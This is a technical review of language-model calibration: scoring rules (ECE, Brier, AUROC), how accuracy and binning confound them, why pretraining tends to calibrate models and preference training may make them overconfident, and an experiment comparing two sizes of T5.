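# Calibration of language models relative to capability trends

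## Calibration, its scores, and how accuracy enters them

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence of predictions and how often they come true. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days for which the service forecast an 80% chance of rain. A language model's answers can also come with a confidence, and the model is calibrated if about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. People who use a language model in medicine or law need it to be calibrated so they can decide which answers to check.

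When a newer model is better calibrated than the one it replaces, it is hard to tell whether someone improved its calibration, whether it answers more questions correctly, or whether its developers changed the training recipe for other reasons and shifted the calibration as a side effect. The difference matters to anyone deciding which methods to copy or fund. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers can present capability gains as progress on safety. A common account holds that models become better calibrated as they grow, and that training on human preferences then makes their calibration worse. Testing this account requires a calibration score, but the usual scores change with accuracy even when a model's confidence stays the same.

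### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Write $c$ for the confidence of an answer, a number between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Strictly, this is *confidence calibration*, which concerns only the answer the model chose. Full calibration requires the probabilities of all possible answers to match their frequencies. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, note that researchers mostly use the weaker version because checking whole distributions is very hard when there are many possible answers.

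Tests don't contain enough answers at exactly 73% confidence to measure their accuracy, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces this practice to a meteorological table that Hallenbeck published in 1920. For each range of forecast probabilities, such as 10% to 20%, the table listed the share of days on which it rained. A *reliability diagram* plots the bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's fall below it.

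*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it, $N$ the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Lower is better. An invented model with 1,000 answers at three confidence levels shows the calculation:

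| Confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Its ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. The *RMS calibration error* squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

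This gives 0.136 for the same model. The RMS error is never below the ECE on the same bins, and the two differ most when a few gaps are much larger than the rest. For example, two bins with the same number of predictions and gaps of 0.05 and 0.25 have an ECE of 0.15 and an RMS error of 0.18. If both gaps were 0.15, both scores would be 0.15.

Published ECE values depend on conventions that differ between papers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equally many predictions in each, while Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use ten bins of equal width. The choice of which predictions to include also affects the result. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE from the most likely option only, and they note that including every option would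 have made the error look smaller. Comparing ECE values across papers is therefore unreliable.

### The Brier score and discrimination

ECE compares averages over groups of answers. The *Brier score* works on one answer at a time and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a model with confidence 0.5 on every answer scores exactly 0.25. The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

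A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The invented model above has an AUROC of 0.65. Halving all its confidences would change its calibration but not its AUROC, which depends only on their order.

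All of these scores assume that every answer is either right or wrong, so someone has to decide which free-text answers count as correct. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested how much this decision matters with GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They graded each answer by its overlap with a reference answer and varied the overlap needed to count as correct. The model's own likelihood for its answer looked worse than other measures of uncertainty when the threshold was below 0.2 and best of all when it was above 0.8.

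### Noise in the bins

ECE can also overstate the calibration error of any model, not just a language model, because a bin with few answers will show a gap by chance. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model has about an 80% chance of being right on each question, and 200 of its answers are sorted into ten bins of 20, the observed accuracy in a bin will differ from the true accuracy by 0.07 on average. ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, and the model gets an ECE of about 0.07 although its true error is zero. With 10,000 answers, the ECE drops to about 0.01. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes this problem to using the same data to estimate the accuracy in each bin and to measure the distance from it.

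The size of this bias also depends on accuracy. Chance variation is largest near 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 100%, so on 200 questions a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 0.09 at 60% accuracy and 0.04 at 95%. On a small benchmark, part of a stronger model's lower ECE may therefore come from this smaller bias rather than from better calibration.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin offset each other. The best number of bins depends on the sample size. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studies the trade-off by assuming a known calibration curve, so the true error can be computed, and measuring how far binned ECE is from it as the numbers of samples and bins change.

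ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. A model might get half its questions right, with confidence 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones. With ten equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.499. With five, all the answers fall in one bin and ECE is 0. The exact definition, without bins, has the same flaw, because moving every confidence by 0.001, to 0.5, lowers ECE from 0.499 to 0.

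SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran propose as a remedy, has no bins. At each confidence level it takes a weighted average of the differences $z - c$ over all answers, with more weight on answers of nearby confidence, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages. It sets the width $\sigma$ of the neighbourhood to the value at which the error equals $\sigma$. There is exactly one such value because a wider neighbourhood never raises the error, and a binary search finds it, so users have no setting to tune. Błasiok and Nakkiran also prove that SmoothECE lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the model with confidences 0.499 and 0.501, $d$ is at most 0.001, so its SmoothECE cannot exceed about 0.06.

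### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways, and the same model can be well calibrated by one measure and poorly calibrated by another.

*Token-probability confidence* comes from the probability that the model gives to an answer token (a word or piece of a word), typically the letter of a multiple-choice option. The lettered format matters because, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, the probability of a correct free-text answer is split among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For open questions they use a variant called P(True), in which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true".

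*Verbalized confidence* is a number or phrase in the answer itself, such as "90% sure". It needs no access to the model's internals, but Huang and colleagues note that it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

*Semantic confidence* is the share of a model's answers that agree in meaning with its most common answer when it is asked the same question many times. If 14 of 20 sampled answers name Paris, in whatever words, the semantic confidence is 0.7.

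### Stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, any of which may change its calibration. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and a model with no other training is a *base model*. All later training is *post-training*.

Post-training usually begins with *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. Alpaca, one such set that Zhu and colleagues use, has 52,000 pairs generated with an OpenAI model. *Preference fine-tuning* comes next, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and directly trains the language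 model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Many recent models also go through *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, such as mathematics problems or programs, whose results a computer can verify.

### The same confidence at two accuracies

Suppose a model has the same confidence $q$ on every answer, and its accuracy is $a$. All answers fall into one bin, and the formulas reduce to

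$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use the case of a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ to explain why calibration scores are hard to compare across models. With $q$ = 0.9, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. A successor that has the same confidence but is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.13. ECE falls by five sixths, although confidence is unchanged on every question, including those the successor gets wrong.

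At 95% accuracy the ECE is again 0.05, since the model is now slightly underconfident, while the Brier score continues to fall, to 0.05. Raising accuracy therefore lowers ECE only until accuracy matches confidence, and an overconfident model has not yet reached that point. Smoothing doesn't change the result here, because with a single confidence value SmoothECE also equals $|a - q|$.

The confidence that real models report is closer to constant than one might expect. Across several sets of questions, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds an average verbalized confidence of 88% in the chosen option. On LifeEval, a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, confidence changed with difficulty, but by too little. For answers with a 20-year radius, which are easier than those with the smallest radius, the models reported 80.5% confidence and were right with probability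 92.0%. The paper also finds a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy, so constant confidence is an extreme case, useful because it keeps the arithmetic simple.

I think raw ECE is still a valid and relevant measure for a user choosing between the two models. The successor, at 85% accuracy, is better calibrated, so someone who trusts its "90%" will be misled less than someone who trusted the predecessor's. But its ECE of 0.05 is not evidence of better uncertainty estimation, because the way the model arrives at its confidence has not changed.

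### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates exactly into a part for calibration and a part for everything else. Take all answers with the same confidence $q_k$, and let $\bar z_k$ be the share of them that are right. The outcomes in this group are zeros and ones with mean $\bar z_k$, so their variance is $\bar z_k(1-\bar z_k)$, and their average squared distance from $q_k$ is that variance plus the squared distance from $q_k$ to the mean. With $n_k$ answers in group $k$, adding up the groups gives

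$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar z_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, \bar z_k (1 - \bar z_k)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the split in this form, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces it to work by Sanders in 1963. The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error when each bin holds a single confidence value. The refinement term is small when the answers within each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Calibeating* (2022) explains the refinement term as the lowest Brier score that can be reached by changing the confidence assigned to each group without moving any answer to another group.

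For the model with constant 90% confidence, the split looks like this:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |

As accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, the Brier score falls by 0.20, and more than half of that fall comes from the refinement term. From 85% to 95%, the entire fall comes from refinement. Yet the model discriminates no better at 95% than at 60%, since its AUROC is 0.5 throughout. The refinement term shrinks with $a(1-a)$, because there is less uncertainty about whether an answer is right when nearly all of them are. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always gives the base rate $a$ scores $a(1-a)$, so the scale of the Brier score shifts with accuracy. A score of 0.13 is excellent for a model that is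 right 60% of the time, because always giving the base rate would score 0.24, but at 85% accuracy always giving the base rate is enough to score 0.13.

### A ceiling for overconfident models

Accuracy also limits how bad ECE can get. Suppose that a model is overconfident throughout, meaning that in every bin the average confidence is at least as high as the accuracy. Each gap is then confidence minus accuracy, the absolute value signs have no effect, and the weighted sum collapses into a difference of two averages:

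$$\mathrm{ECE} = \bar c - a \le 1 - a,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average confidence over all answers. The inequality holds because no confidence exceeds 1. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) uses the same fact as a diagnostic, by computing a second score in which gaps in opposite directions cancel: if it matches ECE in size, all the errors point the same way.

An overconfident model can have an ECE of at most 0.40 at 60% accuracy, 0.15 at 85%, and 0.05 at 95%. An overconfident model with 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.04 therefore has a much lower ECE than one with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, but its ECE is four fifths of the maximum for its accuracy, while the weaker model's is a quarter. The stronger model's average confidence is 99%, so its wrong answers must have an average confidence of at least 80%. The weaker model's average confidence is 70%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models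 via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

The ceiling does not hold for underconfident models, which can have a large ECE even at high accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time with 50% confidence has an ECE of 0.45. The ceiling also does not apply to the RMS error. A model that gives confidence 1.0 to the 90% of its answers that are right and 0.9 to the 10% that are wrong has an ECE of 0.09, just under the ceiling of 0.10, but an RMS error of 0.28.

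### Perfect calibration without information

Constant confidence, like accuracy, can make a calibration score look good. If a model is right 68% of the time and reports 68% confidence on every answer, all its answers fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same confidence, which makes that confidence useless for deciding which answers to check.

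Chidambaram and Ge tried this trick on an image classifier with 85.14% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that number as its confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. They compared this with *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that raises or lowers a model's confidence by dividing its logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) by one fitted number. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.026. The constant cut it to 0.002, and SmoothECE fell just as far. Accuracy stayed the same in both cases, so the constant would have looked better in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. According to Chidambaram and Ge, early studies of language models on question answering reported exactly those two numbers.

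The Brier score revealed the trick in their experiment, since it worsened from 0.227 to 0.275 with the constant and improved to 0.220 with temperature scaling. Those scores cover the probabilities of all 1,000 classes. Studies of language models mostly use a Brier score for correctness alone, which can miss the trick. The invented model in the first table has a Brier score of 0.2205, the sum of a calibration term of 0.0185 and a refinement term of 0.202. If the model always reported 68% confidence, its own accuracy, it would score 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. That is slightly better, even though a constant gives no information about which answers are right.

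AUROC does reflect it, falling from 0.65 to 0.5, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC next to ECE and the Brier score for this reason. AUROC also depends less on accuracy than the other two, since it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Huang and colleagues still count it among the scores that depend on a model's performance, and a stronger model makes its mistakes on different questions, which may be harder or easier to tell apart from the ones it gets right. Comparisons between models of unequal accuracy therefore need to adjust for accuracy, for instance with the *calibration residual*, a model's calibration error minus the error predicted from its capability.

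## Theory: why next-token training calibrates a model and preference training may not

A model minimizes its pretraining loss by matching the frequencies in its training text, but it maximizes its reward in preference fine-tuning by concentrating probability on the answers raters like best. This is a reason to expect base models to be calibrated, but not preference-tuned ones. However, researchers have proved only some steps of the argument for base models, and no step implies that larger models are better calibrated.

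### Cross-entropy as a proper scoring rule

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the average of this loss over the text is the *cross-entropy*. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule. If an event has probability $a$ and a forecaster reports $q$, the expected loss and its slope are

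$$L(q) = -a\ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-a}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $a$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $q = a$.

If a model assigns 70% confidence to a set of answers and 60% of them are right, its expected loss on those answers is 0.696. With 60% confidence, its loss would be 0.673. The model can get this improvement just by replacing 70% with 60% wherever it occurs, without learning anything new about any question.

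*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities lowers its expected loss. This is because, among cases given the same probability, the expected loss is lowest only when that probability equals the observed frequency of the outcome. The condition is a form of *local loss optimality*. It compares the predictor only with remapped versions of itself, not with better-informed predictors, so a calibrated model can still be far from the lowest possible loss.

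Błasiok and colleagues also cover predictors that are nearly optimal. For the squared loss, they show that the most any smooth remapping can reduce the loss is between $s^2$ and $2s$, where $s$ is the smooth calibration error, a measure of miscalibration that doesn't use bins. For example, if no smooth remapping can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, $s$ is at most 0.01. They prove similar bounds for cross-entropy.

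Minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Suppose logistic regression is fit to two equally common classes, with the points of one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and those of the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0% below −1, 50% in the overlap, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, so its best fit is wrong nearly everywhere in the overlap. Remapping its predictions to the true probabilities would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot produce the remapped curve.

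A deep network can learn a simple remapping of its predictions with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a well-trained network will therefore already have made any simple remapping that noticeably lowers its loss. Their argument also accounts for the overconfidence of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which were also trained on cross-entropy. Those networks fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was no longer a guide to their loss on new images, which is the loss that matters for calibration. Language models learn from far larger datasets, often in a single pass, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

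### From tokens to answers

A model could be calibrated on the next token but not on answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", because the probability of the answer "Paris" is split among many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* when a base model's semantic confidence should still be calibrated.

They start with a *collapsing function* $B$, which assigns every possible response $z$ to a question $x$ to one of a finite number of classes. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into the same class, and "Rome" into another. The probability of a class is the sum over its responses:

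$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class. The theory applies to any collapsing function, including one that extracts the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

Now suppose the model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. To lower its confidence, multiply the probability of every response in the largest class by $e^t$, with $t$ negative, and rescale all the probabilities so they again add up to 1. A factor of 0.643 brings 70% down to exactly 60% and leaves the relative probabilities of the different wordings unchanged. More generally, for questions with semantic confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, this adjustment changes the average loss by

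$$\ln(1 - c + c\,e^{t}) - a\,t.$$

This expression is convex and its slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$, so making no adjustment is optimal exactly when $c = a$. In the example, the best adjustment lowers the loss by 0.023 per question, the same as in the yes-or-no case.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated on the classes of $B$ if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its cross-entropy. The proof holds for every model and every set of questions, but it does not show that pretraining produces a model for which no such adjustment helps.

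They base that on an assumption from Błasiok and colleagues that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. A later theorem by Błasiok and others partly supports this assumption. It shows that if training minimizes the loss over slightly larger networks, no adjustment that a small network can represent would lower the loss further. But the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, which nobody has proved for real language models.

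The adjustment also has to be easy to learn, and it is not obvious that it is for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token on. Let $g$ be the chance that a response ends up in the largest class, given the text so far and a candidate next token. The adjusted model multiplies the candidate's probability by $1 - g + g\,e^t$ and then rescales.

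In the example, a response that begins with "Paris" is certain to end up in the largest class, so "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability as the first token. "Rome" gains a third. The probability of "The" stays the same if the chance of a Paris answer after it is still 70%, and the model makes the correction at a later token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can calculate all these changes from the original token probabilities and the values of $g$. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent if the model has access to $g$, but not that training will find it.

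They therefore conjecture that a base model is semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This doesn't require predicting which answer is correct. For instance, a model that answers "Paris" in 70% of samples and "Rome" in 30% must be able to predict that split before answering.

### Testing whether models can predict their own answers

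Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models to solve problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a bare answer, a full sentence or *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before the answer. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept only the final answers. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model, to give those answers immediately. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the model's own, regardless of which answers were correct.

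When the adapter came close, the original model was also well calibrated. The adapters did poorly on chain-of-thought responses and on the smallest model's sentence responses, and calibration was poor there too. This fits the conjecture, but the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and response style, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the poorly calibrated cases involved chain of thought, which differs from direct answering in more ways than how predictable the answer is.

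### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence, because they can usually predict what kind of answer they will give. The argument can also apply to instruction tuning, which still uses cross-entropy. RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks do not minimize a proper loss on the answers, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, although it doesn't rule it out. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations and in a comparison of a Mistral base model with two fine-tuned Zephyr versions.

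Chain of thought can break calibration even in a base model. On a hard mathematics problem, the model can't predict its final answer before doing the working, so it can't make the early adjustments that calibration requires. The model can also be underconfident. If 60% of its reasoning attempts on each question reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is nearly always right, but the model's semantic confidence is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern in base models on GSM8K.

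The theory does not involve the number of parameters. A small model that knows little can meet the theory's conditions by spreading its probability over many answers, even if it is right less often than a large model that also meets them. So the theory does not imply the first half of the common account, that calibration improves with size. Size could still matter indirectly if small models are worse at predicting their own answers or at learning the adjustments. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's poor result on sentence responses suggests this, but it is only one data point.

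### Calibrated on text, but not on the test

The strict argument applies only if the evaluation questions come from the model's training distribution. A pretraining corpus is much broader than a benchmark, and a model can be well calibrated over the whole corpus because its errors in different subjects offset each other. Answers at 70% confidence might be right 80% of the time in one subject and 60% in another. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that a large and varied corpus probably contains enough text like the usual benchmarks. The model would also have to recognize each type of question to adjust its confidence separately for that type. They consider this likely for the datasets they used, which are easy to tell apart.

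This defence is weaker when the training text itself is wrong. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a myth. A model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 70%, and it is then perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text. On a test that marks the myth as wrong, however, it is wrong at 70% confidence. A benchmark of such questions would show severe overconfidence even though pretraining had worked correctly. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they did not test this.

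### The optimum of preference training

In RLHF, developers train the model $\pi$ to get a high reward $r$ without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model from which this stage starts. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

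The *KL divergence* is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective doesn't compare the model's probabilities with how often its answers are right. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, another has a 30% chance, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while a model that always gives the first earns 0.70. A user who asks only once would also prefer the first answer. But a model that always gives it assigns 100% probability to an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

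The KL penalty prevents the model from going all the way to 100%. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

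Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same form in statistical physics, as the Boltzmann distribution, and in control theory. DPO has the same optimum.

The constant $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so the new ratio is the old one times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. If a calibrated reference model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reward is higher by $2\beta$ for the 70% answer, the odds of 7 to 3 increase by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and that answer's probability rises to about 94.5%. If the answer is still right 70% of the time, the model is overconfident by more than 24 points. If the two rewards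 are equal, the probabilities don't change and the model stays calibrated.

A reward difference of $2\beta$ is small in practice. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Reward models usually assume that raters prefer one answer to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a difference of $2\beta$ corresponds to a preference of 55% to 45%. Slocum and colleagues calculate that an 80% to 20% preference would turn two equally likely answers into 99.9999% and 0.0001%. These are the probabilities at the optimum, which a training run of limited length may not reach.

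The KL penalty limits the distortion but doesn't prevent it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the KL divergence at the optimum is at most the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. In the example, the bound is 0.49 and the actual divergence is 0.19. The divergence would have to be 0.02 or less to guarantee that no answer's probability moves by more than 10 percentage points.

### Rewards that follow the model's own probabilities

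The reward might also be higher for answers that the reference model already considers likely. Suppose it is proportional to the log-probability, $r(y) = 1.5\,\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1.5} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{2.5}.$$

The 70% answer moves to about 89%, because $0.7^{2.5}$ is 0.410 and $0.3^{2.5}$ is 0.049.

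A milder version of this occurs even when the reward matches the raters' preferences exactly. If raters prefer the 70% answer 70% of the time and $\beta$ = 1, the optimum squares the odds and gives that answer a probability of 84.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this bias to the reference model, whose log-odds add to those of the raters. The bias disappears only when the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

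Rewarding only correct answers has a similar effect, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. If the reference model is calibrated and can't tell which of its 70% answers are wrong, the average reward is 0.7 for the likelier answer and 0.3 for the other. At $\beta$ = 0.1, this difference is enough to raise the likelier answer's probability to 99.2%, which makes the model overconfident.

These calculations apply to the kinds of answers that were rewarded in training, which are mostly chat responses, but most calibration tests use multiple-choice letters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model learns to favour preferred responses more strongly than people do, generalises this to new pairs of responses, and so puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. This is a plausible explanation of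 overconfidence on multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't follow from the formula for the optimum.

### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling with a temperature $T$ raises the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 2.5 therefore exactly undoes a reward that raised the probabilities to the power 2.5, returning the 89% answer to 70% and every other answer to its old probability. Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature to correct most of an RLHF model's miscalibration, though this does not prove that the reward in their training had this form.

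A reward that favours the likelier answer by a fixed amount is harder to undo, because the temperature required depends on the original confidence:

| Confidence before | After a fixed gap of $2\beta$ | Temperature that undoes it | After the power 2.5 | Temperature that undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90.0% | 11.0 | 62.3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 3.4 | 89.3% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.9 | 99.6% | 2.5 |

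If developers choose the temperature that returns the 94.5% answer to 70%, the answer that started at 55% ends at 66%, and the one that started at 90% ends at 78%. When there are only two answers, subtracting a constant from the log-odds of the likelier one would undo the shift exactly. Platt scaling, an older correction for yes-or-no predictions, includes such a constant, but temperature scaling does not.

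A single temperature comes closer to correcting the effect of a reward for correct answers. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a temperature of 5.7 restores an answer that had a 70% probability before preference training to 70%. The same temperature returns an answer that started at 55% to 55%, and one that started at 90% to 86%. So a single temperature can work fairly well if preference training mainly reinforces answers in proportion to how likely they are to be right.

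Temperature scaling cannot help when the reward favours the less likely answer. With a reward gap of $2\beta$ in favour of the 30% answer, the 70% answer falls to 24% and is no longer the model's first choice. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain that temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, so it can't restore the original first choice. They also prove that it is the only linear correction of the logits that always leaves the model's choice unchanged. Any more flexible linear correction, such as adding a different constant to each logit, can change some answers and therefore the accuracy.

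The exact repair also works only for answers of a single token, such as multiple-choice letters. In longer answers, standard temperature scaling rescales the probabilities at every token, which is different from raising the probability of the whole answer to a power. Slocum and colleagues therefore change the training objective by splitting the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights. The ratio of the weights acts as a temperature on whole responses.

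When the reward gap varies from question to question, a correction that uses only the final probability cannot undo all of the damage. Suppose a favourable reward raises one answer from 70% to 94.5%, while another starts at 94.5% and stays there because its alternatives earn the same reward. The correction has to treat both answers alike. If the two kinds are equally common and the reference model was calibrated, lowering both to about 82% makes the model calibrated again, but it then gives both answers the same confidence even though the first is much more likely to be wrong.

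## Experiments that vary model size within a family

Several experiments have found better calibration in larger models, although the theory gives no direct reason to expect it. The cleanest experiments compare models from one family, which share an architecture, training data and recipe and differ mainly in their number of parameters. Accuracy usually rises with size too, so calibration error may fall because larger models assign confidence better or because they are right more often at the same confidence.

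### Two sizes of T5

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that larger language models were better calibrated than smaller ones, the opposite of earlier findings for image classifiers. They compared 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, a model trained on web text to fill in missing words, including UnifiedQA, which other researchers had fine-tuned from T5 on many question-answering datasets. They tested the models on a group of multiple-choice datasets and on the harder MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

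| Model and test | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 11B | ECE, 3B | ECE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, multiple-choice group | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 0.206 |
| UnifiedQA, multiple-choice group | 0.769 | 0.816 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| T5, MMLU | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, MMLU | 0.437 | 0.479 | 0.222 | 0.175 |

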